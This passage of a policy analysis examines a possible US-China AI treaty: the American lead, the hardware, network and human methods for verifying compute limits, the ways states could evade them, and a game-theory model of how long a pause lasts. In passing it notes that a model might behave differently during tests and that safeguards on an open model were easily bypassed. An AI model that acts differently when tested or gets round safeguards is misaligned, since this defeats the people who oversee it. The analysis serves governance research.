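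Both sides are probably partly right. The American lead in compute is large and likely to grow, but the lead in models is short and hard to protect. Washington's main offer to Beijing is chips, which Huawei is in no position to replace by 2028. So the claim that American leverage is about to run out looks weak, though Beijing might decide to do without American chips rather than depend on them. Under a treaty, Washington would mostly give up a lead of a few months in models. The danger of the next models would be a better reason for a president to negotiate quickly than the fear of losing leverage.

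A treaty could also preserve the American advantage in compute. The MIRI draft would let the United States keep its chips, and Washington would give up its export controls only if it chose to trade them for Chinese safety commitments.

### What a few months buy

The best evidence of how much a lead helps security comes from cyber defence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but, because of its hacking abilities, gave it only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months after the announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with strong hacking abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

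Five months was therefore enough to find a great many security holes, but how much that head start helps depends on how quickly defenders fix them and get the fixes to users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

An American agency with the only model of this kind could also use the same months to attack, by finding ways into Chinese networks and keeping some of that access after China caught up. A few months matter less for most other military purposes, since armed forces usually take years to buy equipment and train people to use it, but they would matter more if AI progress suddenly took off.

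The number of months is also a poor guide to the difference in ability. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A six-month lead is worth far more if it includes such a jump, and each month of lead is worth more if progress speeds up.

A slight lead has been very profitable. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. The newsletter Interconnects explains that the best closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible, and many customers pay for that. Once an open model can do a task, the price collapses. On AISI's simulated network, for instance, a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

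So American companies earn their premium by staying ahead as models improve, and most of their past leads have lasted only until the next good open model came out. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* calculates that DeepSeek V3 had practically matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on the tests of the time by December 2024. Plan A would remove much of this premium, and the MIRI draft would leave American companies with no new models to sell.

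### What to measure next

The most useful number over the next year would be the gap on private tests between the best American model and the best Chinese one, open or closed. Government testers could measure it for Chinese models trained mainly after the 17 February deadline for rented computing. If the gap grew from eight months to a year or more, the controls would probably be working, and waiting to bargain would look more attractive. If Chinese models stayed within about six months despite having less compute, the case for bargaining soon would be stronger.

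A separate test could show how much Chinese models depend on distillation. American companies could record when they tighten access to a model and check whether the next Chinese releases fall further behind on the skills that model was best at. If a Chinese model was first to some important ability, that would be stronger evidence of independent progress, because it couldn't have copied that ability from an American model.

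Chip production and smuggling would show whether export controls can keep limiting China's supply of chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. If Chinese memory makers produce more in 2027 than that forecast assumes, the controls would have less time left than their supporters think. If enforcement improves, smuggled chips should become more expensive in China, and the gap between Malaysia's export records and China's import records should narrow.

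Large sales of H200s would make this evidence harder to interpret. If China bought a million of them and its models kept pace with American ones, nobody could tell whether the controls had failed or the United States had sold China the chips it needed.

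## Whether secret AI development could be detected

A president could not responsibly limit American AI companies without a way to check that China was keeping to the same limits. American officials already know a fair amount about Chinese AI because Chinese companies publish papers and release open-weight models. But after a treaty, Beijing would have a reason to hide the projects that mattered most.

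Verification would focus on chips because they are much easier to find than code and come from very few places. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a paper by United Nations advisers, says that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. It adds that developers' reports about themselves can't replace outside checks.

### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a system in which each country declares how its large data centres are used. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declarations are true, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that no data centres are hidden.

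Suppose a treaty capped the size of training runs and required every new model to pass a test of whether it could help someone make biological weapons. A Chinese company declares a run below the cap and hands over a model that passes. Inspectors would need evidence that this model came from the declared run and that it is the model the company is using. They would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time, since the company could have used the same chips to train a second model. And the company might have another data center in a different province. Finding that data center is an ordinary intelligence problem, but the other checks require inspectors to determine what a chip has been computing, which no arms control inspector has ever had to do.

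The study covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues also warn that a country can follow a technical rule while defeating its purpose. For example, a model trained with less compute than the cap allows might still be dangerous.

### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle check everything on the list by itself, so a cheater would have to get past all of them.

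Security features inside the chips could give the most detailed evidence. Some chips can already block startup if the software is unapproved, or sign a statement of which program they ran. Under a treaty, these features would also record each chip's work for inspectors to analyse. Chips could also show roughly where they are by answering coded messages from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

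A government could defeat this by extracting the secret key that a chip uses to sign its messages and having another machine answer in the chip's place. It could also tamper with the chip's design before manufacture. Each side would suspect the other's suppliers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in one of its chips, and the US government would be unlikely to trust Huawei's account of what a Huawei chip had done. This layer has unsolved technical problems, and governments might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

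The next layer, outside the chips, is network taps, which record the data passing through a cable. Chips that are training a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, so taps between them would reveal a lot. Taps on the cables leaving the building would reveal less but cost much less. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the cost at under 0.01% of the data centre's for the outer cables and about 0.2% to 1.5% for the inner ones. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million and about $20 million to $150 million, respectively.

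*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes how taps on the outer cables could work without anyone reading the traffic. Each tap turns the data into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data and can't be used to reconstruct them. Later, an auditor picks some hashes and demands the original data, which go to a secure facility for checking. The company can't substitute innocent data, because the hash wouldn't match.

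Auditors could rely on a small sample only if cheating required lying about a large number of jobs. If they re-ran one job in every thousand, chosen at random, a company that had lied about 5,000 jobs would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection, but a company that needed to lie about only 500 would have a 61% chance.

A cheater might hide information in the timing of messages or in faint variations in the signal. Hashes would not capture this information, so the design includes a gateway to remove it. The gateway would not stop an employee from carrying results out on a drive, so guards would still have to search people at the door.

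The third layer is physical sensors, such as power meters, which can show how hard the chips in a building are working. Inspectors would re-run parts of the declared work to confirm how much computing it took, then compare the total with what the sensors recorded. If the declared work accounted for nearly all the recorded activity, the chips could have done little undeclared work.

The limit that inspectors could enforce on training runs depends on their margin of error. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could explain an impressive 97% of them, about 2.2 million would remain unexplained. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, takes about 700,000 chip-hours. The unexplained chip-hours would be enough for three such runs, but would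 provide only about 3% of a run of 10^26 FLOP. The same inspectors could therefore enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP but not the one in the MIRI draft.

A company could also exaggerate how much computing its declared work needed and use the difference for something else. Baker and colleagues list tests for such exaggeration as an unsolved problem. Re-running the declared work also requires computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call "a tall order". They doubt that power readings alone could distinguish training from other work if a government were trying to disguise the training.

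The other three layers depend on people. A whistleblower programme would let staff report violations privately to inspectors. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies could recruit sources, intercept messages and break into networks. Any of these methods could expose a false declaration or a hidden building, and none needs new technology.

Nobody knows how well they would work. A government could staff a secret project with a small number of loyal people and threaten their families. Some people lie well in interviews. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could easily abuse them. Washington can collect intelligence without a treaty or China's permission. But the American government might be unable to show its evidence to other countries without exposing a source, and a break-in that came to light could damage the agreement it was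 meant to protect.

Several mediocre detection methods could still work well together. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of exposing a secret project, it would have only a 22% chance of escaping all three. Actual methods would not be entirely independent, though, because a project with a staff small and loyal enough to produce no whistleblowers would also be harder for spies to penetrate.

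### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have all six layers. But they expect that a determined government could probably evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view in November 2024. They thought most methods needed years of research, but stressed that access could often substitute for technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to check that none were removed. Governments could start doing this immediately if they were willing to admit each other's inspectors.

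In one of the more promising proposals, inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups, which would require only modest changes to existing equipment. Chips training a model together have to exchange enormous updates, while a model answering questions sends out only a small amount of text. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full update at a byte per parameter is a terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, a group would need more than a day to send it, so ordinary training would become impractically slow, but the chips could still serve customers.

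A cheater would respond with training methods that exchange updates less often or compress them. Such methods exist, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on chips in separate places reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. The limit would also be less effective against training in which a model mostly produces answers and is graded on them, since much of that looks like ordinary use.

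Scher and Thiergart also thought engineers could design and test one kind of add-on device in less than two years. The device would put a secure processor beside each existing chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it connects to.

As of 2026, the public verification projects are still pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two of them. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that records the traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200s and recomputes some of the work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has put its equipment on racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. Lucid's project is the more informative because the attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including the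 failures. Both pilots are far smaller than a frontier data centre, which can hold hundreds of thousands of chips, compared with a few dozen in a rack.

The designs have improved, though. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes a reference design that would not need chips trusted by both governments. Powerful computers in sealed-off rooms would re-run the work, while small, simple devices would do the hashing, compare the results and control what information leaves the rooms. Each side would need to trust only its own simple devices, which are much easier to inspect for tampering than an AI chip with billions of transistors.

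Plan A is more optimistic than Baker and colleagues. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that the equipment to monitor data centres could be ready in one to two years. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That is affordable, and roughly in line with Cankaya's figures. The timetable is less convincing, since it is about the same as the one Scher and Thiergart gave for their add-on device in 2024. Such estimates count from the start of a serious, well-funded effort, and so far only a few dozen people have worked on the problem.

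### How many chips could stay hidden

Finding hidden data centres is harder than watching known ones. Satellite images can help, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes them as one of several tools for monitoring an agreement. But a government that expected satellite surveillance could build underground or put its chips in an ordinary factory. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips from the few plants that make them, rather than rely on finding the buildings.

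Plan A relies on the same approach. The United States and China would put auditors in chip factories to see where new chips went, and trace existing ones through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Plan A estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most of those would be in large data centres, which Kokotajlo thinks contain about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress.

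The scenario has roughly 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the remaining 1.5% is 3 million. A comment below *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the scenario's own lower estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody later finds the project.

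These percentages are shares of the world's chips, but Astral Codex Ten describes the result as confidence that at least 98.5% of China's chips are under inspection. If China had a tenth of the world's compute in 2029, as it has had recently, it would have 20 million H100-equivalents. Hiding 1.5% of those would give it 300,000, but the median estimate of 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents would be 7.5% of China's chips and nearly as much compute as OpenAI has today.

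How dangerous that is depends on what the treaty limits. The following times assume that H100s work at 40% of their peak speed and that the project can use them all together, which would be difficult in practice for the largest cluster:

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to train with 10^24 FLOP | Time to train with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
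| 1.5 million | 28 minutes | 46 hours |

To enforce the MIRI draft's limit, inspectors would have to find clusters of about 1,000 chips. A cluster that size could fit in a modest building and is close to or below the size of the smallest projects that Baker and colleagues considered. A violation that small would not give a decisive advantage by itself, because companies have already trained models with more than 10^24 FLOP. But under a halt, nobody else would be advancing AI, so a secret project could gain an advantage with relatively few chips.

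Plan A can tolerate far more hidden chips because the open projects would keep advancing with many more chips. By the plan's calculations, a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to achieve an explosion in AI progress that gave it a decisive advantage. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading labs had before the deal. It gives one author's estimate of a roughly 10% chance that such a project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. These numbers come from the team's own model, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remains very uncertain.

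A project of that size would also have to hide its electricity use. One and a half million H100s would draw about a gigawatt before cooling, although newer chips would need less for the same work. One scenario places a Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric station, which would presumably save it from building conspicuous power lines. It would still need construction crews, engineers and smuggled chips, and any of the people involved might talk.

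Chip smuggling into China shows how weak chip tracking is today. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. In a more recent case, Epoch AI reports, prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 80,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in just over a month. Sales records would not show where those chips ended up.

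These losses would matter less as the world's stock grew. Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be about a third of 1% of the 2029 stock in Plan A. It would therefore matter more to track new chips, most of which are made in Taiwan, where American officials have influence. This arrangement is less favorable to Beijing, which would have to rely largely on American companies' records to count American chips. Inspectors would also need to be stationed permanently in Chinese factories, because China could otherwise build up a hidden stock of its own chips.

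A cheater could also split up the work. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist consider a developer that divides a training run to stay below a legal threshold, and conclude that cloud companies could probably notice. That is encouraging for American regulation, but a Chinese cloud company might be helping with the deception. Ordinary phones and computers are less of a worry, because *Plan A* estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world, which no government could use secretly.

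### What counting chips would miss

Knowing where all the chips were would not show whether the models had civil or military uses. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is fairly hopeful that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years, but he expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. To find out whether a drone chose its own targets, an inspector would have to examine its software, which the owner could change the next day.

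A limit on capability would avoid this problem, but inspectors would still have to recognise dangerous research. Kokotajlo warns that a company could disguise work on superintelligence as harmless safety research, and that a few government auditors might miss it. If the auditors came once a month, the company could also do the work after they left. Partly for this reason, he wants research data centres to publish records of their work as it happens.

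Better software would also make a hidden cluster more dangerous, even with no added chips. A commenter in *Additional research for Plan A* calculates from a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power that 1.5 million H100s could match at least 1.5 million brains. If somebody discovered how to train AI as efficiently as people learn, a secret project would have ample hardware.

A Plan A co-author answered that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and that large leaps that work on little compute seem to be rare. Plan A would also slow the search for better methods, but this conflicts with its demand for open research, because a hidden laboratory could read everything the open ones published and use its own chips only for the forbidden steps.

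Keeping the research secret would not entirely solve this. In the discussion of Plan A under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant proposed banning publication and putting Chinese officials and researchers in American labs, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another pointed out that if anyone then found a very efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would know about it and each could use it in secret.

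Kokotajlo makes a more general argument against worrying about small secret projects. If 100,000 hidden chips were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, he says, the leading companies could do it in a few months with the chips they already have, so anyone who fears a hidden project should fear having no treaty more. He is right about the danger of racing, but his argument doesn't make a treaty easier to enforce. If progress needs so few chips, it is dangerous both to have a treaty and not to have one. A president could reasonably prefer not to have one, because American companies, which have far more compute than China, would still be free to respond.

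### Inspectors as spies

Arms control also has an older problem. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should usually prefer to agree on lower levels of arms, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that each side needs to see enough of the other's arms to know that it is complying, but what it sees may also help it attack. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough for each side to trust the deal without leaving either less safe than it would be with no deal, and often there is no such level.

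Information that helps to establish whether a government has forbidden weapons can also help to find its leaders and air defences. Iraq is the main example. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors searched the country for weapons of mass destruction, and Saddam Hussein's government complained, with some justification, that they were spying for its enemies. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspectors' monitoring equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications.

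For the United States, the most obvious danger from Chinese inspectors is theft. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors might also learn how a company trains its models, or see what its customers, including American government agencies, type into them. They would learn where the power and cooling systems were, which would help anyone planning sabotage. Monitoring devices attached to an American data centre could also give hackers a way in.

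The United States would probably have more to lose commercially from inspections, because the weights of its best models are secret, while the best Chinese models are mostly open-weight. But Washington knows much less about what the Chinese armed forces are doing with AI or how many chips Beijing has, and it would gain more from learning those things. Beijing would fear that a complete list of its data centres could be used to choose targets, and a government that censors its own press would dislike having foreigners interview its engineers in private.

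AI may be unusually well suited to avoiding this problem, because computers can prove facts about data without revealing the data. Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes that a chip with suitable hardware could confirm that a model had passed an evaluation and disclose nothing else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes similar reports on how much compute a company had used, or which data and training techniques. Missile silos can't be checked this way, because an inspector who counts the missiles also learns where they are.

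When inspectors need to re-run secret work, the two sides could limit how fast information leaves the room. At 1,000 bits a second, smuggling out a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but an important research idea might fit in ten kilobytes, which would take 80 seconds. The limit could therefore protect the models much better than the methods behind them. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, would in principle protect both by proving that a computation followed the rules without revealing it, but they are still far too slow for routine use on large models.

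Similar ideas have been tried in nuclear arms control, with discouraging results. In the late 1990s, American and Russian scientists worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on instruments that would examine a sealed container and show only whether its contents had the properties of a weapon. It was hard to convince the owner that the instrument revealed nothing else, and to convince the inspector that it wasn't rigged. The two governments never included such instruments in a treaty. Equipment for verifying an AI treaty would raise the same suspicions, and a rigged device could expose the best American models to theft.

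How much verification would endanger American secrets depends on the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, the United States would take the largest intelligence risk at the start, when inspectors would need continuous access to the chips and the protective equipment would not be ready. Existing models would remain worth stealing because nobody could legally train better ones. Plan A reduces the risk of theft by giving most research methods away, but the United States would then no longer have those methods as secrets.

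### Which limits inspectors could check

Inspectors with access to declared data centres could use existing technology to count the chips and make sure none were removed. They could also confirm that a data centre was switched off and therefore not training anything. A total shutdown would be the easiest limit to check at known sites, but both detailed treaty proposals reject it because people would lose the models they already use. A ban on releasing open-weight models would also be easy to check.

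With a few years of serious investment, inspectors could probably confirm that the chips in a declared data centre were running only approved models, or that a training run had stayed below a fairly high cap. The methods exist on paper and in small pilots. Estimates of one or two years seem optimistic for equipment that has to withstand a hostile intelligence service, particularly if neither government has started paying for it on a large scale.

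A ceiling on capability, which Plan A depends on, would take longer to verify than a cap on compute. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing models as still in its early stages. Even if inspectors could prove they had tested the right model, they might not know how capable it was, especially if it behaved differently during tests. The MIRI draft's compute cap is simpler to measure, but it is so low that small hidden clusters could exceed it. The draft would also ban certain research that a few people could do with a whiteboard and a handful of chips.

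Some limits may never be verifiable, such as a promise not to let AI choose military targets. A government could also promise to delete a dangerous model but secretly keep a copy. Inspectors might find the many chips needed to run that copy on a large scale, but they could never prove that no copy remained. This is one reason to reach an agreement before anyone trains such a model.

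## How long an agreement could hold as computing power grows

A pause that inspectors can verify well in its first year might still leave the United States exposed in its third, because companies may keep adding chips while the models are frozen. A country that cheats later would then have more computing power to cheat with. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly this could undermine an agreement.

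Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes about a generic leader and follower but takes several key numbers from estimates for the United States and China. Catch-up time is how long China would need to reach the American level if the United States stopped. The response window is how long the United States would have to detect and respond to a secret Chinese advance before that advance became decisive.

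### A leader that pauses alone

Suppose the United States stops improving its models and China does not. China advances through its own research, at a speed *a*, and through diffusion, as its developers copy, steal or learn American methods. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. If the gap at the start is G₀, China catches up after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG₀ / a

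The ratio u compares diffusion with China's own research at the moment the United States stops. The American lead is G₀ / (a + δG₀) months, which is how long China would take to catch up if it kept up its initial speed. China would slow down as it approached the stationary frontier, because it would have less left to copy.

If the lead is six months and China takes twelve months to catch up, u in the formula is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 80% of China's initial progress. China closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 31% in the next six. A country that kept up the same initial speed through its own research alone would catch up in six months.

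The twelve months is an assumption. Lifland and colleagues put the lead at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up. Gan infers the importance of diffusion from those figures. The share is 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

On these numbers, the United States would lose its whole lead in models if it paused alone for a year, but it might still win the race. In one of Gan's simulations, the United States pauses for three years and China overtakes the frozen American models. But China then has nobody ahead to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the American speed. American companies restart with all the chips they have accumulated and are still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. China has the better models for a period, which could do great harm if China used them to attack American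 networks, but this is a smaller loss than people usually mean by "losing to China".

A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead with little capability research. In the simulation, American companies use half their compute for this research at full speed, but about 0.85% would be enough to avoid being overtaken. At that level, though, their lead would shrink to almost nothing, and so would the time to react. At 0.5%, China would overtake them in about 20 months.

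The way a country slows down also affects the risk. Gan tests a rule that caps the monthly risk from American AI, and another that makes companies do their research with older models. If China keeps racing, the risk cap raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and the older-models rule raises it to 87%, even though both make American AI safer. Both rules slow American companies mostly at the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous, which lets a less careful China catch up then. A rule that spreads the delay more evenly, with 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety, lowers the risk to 41%.

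This is a problem for Lifland and colleagues, who think a well-run risk cap would be the best domestic regime because it slows companies down late. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research is a very small version of the older-models rule. But the increases in risk depend on the assumption that all danger ends when the first country finishes. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in a race and 97% under the older-models rule, so the rule lowers the risk slightly.

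Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI progress by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable. Lifland and colleagues likewise expect domestic measures to gain a year or so at most, but an international agreement to gain years or even decades.

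### What a longer pause would gain

The simulations cover a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if the United States alone pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, and to 27% if both countries pause for 12 months.

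China's participation in a one-year pause would reduce the risk by only two percentage points. A treaty would make a longer pause possible, because the United States can't pause alone for more than a year without being overtaken. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months to 2.3%.

These very low figures depend on safety research being highly productive. In Gan's calibration, a year of research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two-thirds. Nobody has measured this effect. The figure comes from fitting the model to a guess by Lifland and colleagues that careful regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%.

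They also require the danger to end for everyone once one country completes the takeoff, perhaps because it uses its AI to stop anyone else's from causing a disaster. If the danger lasts until the second country finishes too, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79% instead of 7%. China would still have to complete its takeoff, and in the simulation it learns about safety half as fast as the United States. A treaty that stopped both countries for two years might therefore achieve little unless it also set terms for what happens after they restart.

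### The price of deterrence

Gan assigns both countries the same payoffs to test whether they would keep a pause. Survival is worth 1, and control over the world afterward is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks the pause and the other doesn't respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither develops AI, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

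| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 90% × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country breaks out and its rival does not respond | 80% × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 60% × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival advances | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With inspections, a country that breaks the agreement risks being caught in time for its rival to resume racing, which leaves both with a payoff of 1.0. The threat to resume is credible because the rival gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

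A breakout is therefore worth 3.2 if undetected and 1.0 if detected, while keeping the agreement is worth 2.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 32%, since 68% × 3.2 + 32% × 1.0 is about 2.5.

Suppose inspectors would detect a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month. Their chance of detecting it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m × w = 0.383. With a 12-month window, a 32% chance requires a fairly undemanding detection rate of at least 0.032 a month, or one detection every 31 months on average.

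The two governments would also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating (2.5 instead of 1.0), and Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each one's payoff by 27 × m, so neither would accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. At that rate, inspectors need 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of catching a breakout. If the response window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout would outweigh the gain from the agreement.

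A president might find this definition of deterrence alarming. At the minimum level of monitoring, a Chinese breakout attempt would succeed 68% of the time. The agreement holds only because Chinese leaders, weighing the odds with these payoffs, decide not to try. If they valued control of the future more highly than they do in the model, or liked to gamble, they might try.

Even if both governments spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, a breakout at the start of the pause would have a 51% chance of success. To reduce that to 10%, monitoring would have to be about three and a half times as intensive, and its cost would have to fall by more than two-thirds for the governments to be willing to pay for it.

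### Why the time to respond shrinks

During a pause, neither country's AI models improve, so the visible American lead doesn't change. But Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months. This matches the roughly fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, though the world's total stock of AI compute grew more slowly. In Gan's model, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. A Chinese project that starts late in the pause therefore has the same gap to close as one that starts early, but closes it faster.

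| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Detections needed per month | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country. After 18 months the agreement is still worth slightly more than that, and after 24 months it is worth less. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at 24 months, but neither government would want to pay them to do so. The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, the latest date at which Gan finds cooperation can be sustained.

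A treaty with fixed inspection standards could fail without anyone noticing. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breakout would be quick enough when the treaty begins. A year later, China could catch up in 8.61 months, so the same inspectors would discover the violation only after it had succeeded.

### What would make an agreement last longer

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If monitoring cost half as much, both countries could sustain the agreement until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. After that, a breakout could not succeed before the scheduled restart. At twice the cost, the countries would never sign.

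The date of 18.9 months applies only if the United States restarts its programme the moment it learns of a violation. A delay of one month brings the date forward to month 14.8, and a delay of two months to month 10.9. Each month that Washington spent arguing about the evidence or reassembling its research teams would therefore shorten the time an agreement could hold by about four months.

The agreement would also last longer if the treaty required both countries to do as much safety research as the leader. In the basic model, China does less than the United States. If inspectors could confirm that both met the requirement, a 36-month pause would carry about a third less risk. Applying that reduction to the payoffs raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The gain would disappear if checking the safety work raised the cost of monitoring by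 more than 27%, which is a real possibility because Lifland and colleagues expect regulators to have great difficulty telling safety research from capability research.

The United States could also lengthen the window on its own. Halving the rate of diffusion, through better security at American companies, would raise the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of China's research capacity, roughly the aim of tighter chip controls, would raise it to 13.3 months. Gan doesn't estimate how hard either would be, so we can't tell from these figures which deserves more money.

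### When the two countries are nearly equal

An agreement between similar countries would be harder to keep. In the basic model, the United States has a long window for an agreement because China depends on copying, which slows as China gets closer. If China had more chips of its own, its progress would not slow in the same way. If it were still six months behind but copying supplied 61% of its initial progress instead of 81%, the agreement would last only until month 8. If China had as much compute as the United States, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could then reach an agreement at half the assumed cost, but not at the full cost.

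This is an argument against offering Beijing chips in exchange for signing a treaty, which Sebastian Mallaby would consider. The chips would shorten the time Washington had to respond if Beijing cheated.

If two countries have equally good models, neither has a lead to protect it, so any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. Gan therefore asks how far ahead a cheater would need to be to have a decisive advantage. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, no agreement would hold. If it took 12 months, the agreement would last until month 12.4, and if it took 18, until month 22.8.

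A larger American lead would give Washington more time to respond but make China a less willing partner. If both countries expect the United States to do well in a race, China gains less from a pause and has more reason to cheat. Raising the American share of control after a race from 50% to 55% brings the last date forward from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60% it is month 2.9. The model treats response time and China's willingness separately, so it does not show which effect would be stronger.

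### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and calls the other national values illustrative too. Reasonable-looking choices for the cost of monitoring give answers ranging from "never" to "almost the whole pause". At a cost of 27, monitoring would consume more than half of what each country gains from cooperating on the first day. That seems high if the cost is only money, since Kokotajlo expects verification equipment to add at most about 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

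But the expense of monitoring may matter less than the information it exposes. The model leaves out what inspectors could steal or learn about targets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. If more intensive monitoring also exposed more American secrets, the United States might refuse it well before the equipment became too expensive.

Beijing would worry about an American breakout, and Gan assumes that China would have 12 months to respond to one at any point in the pause. But American companies would be adding chips too, which could shorten China's window as well. If it did, and an American breakout became decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the agreement would last only until month 12.4.

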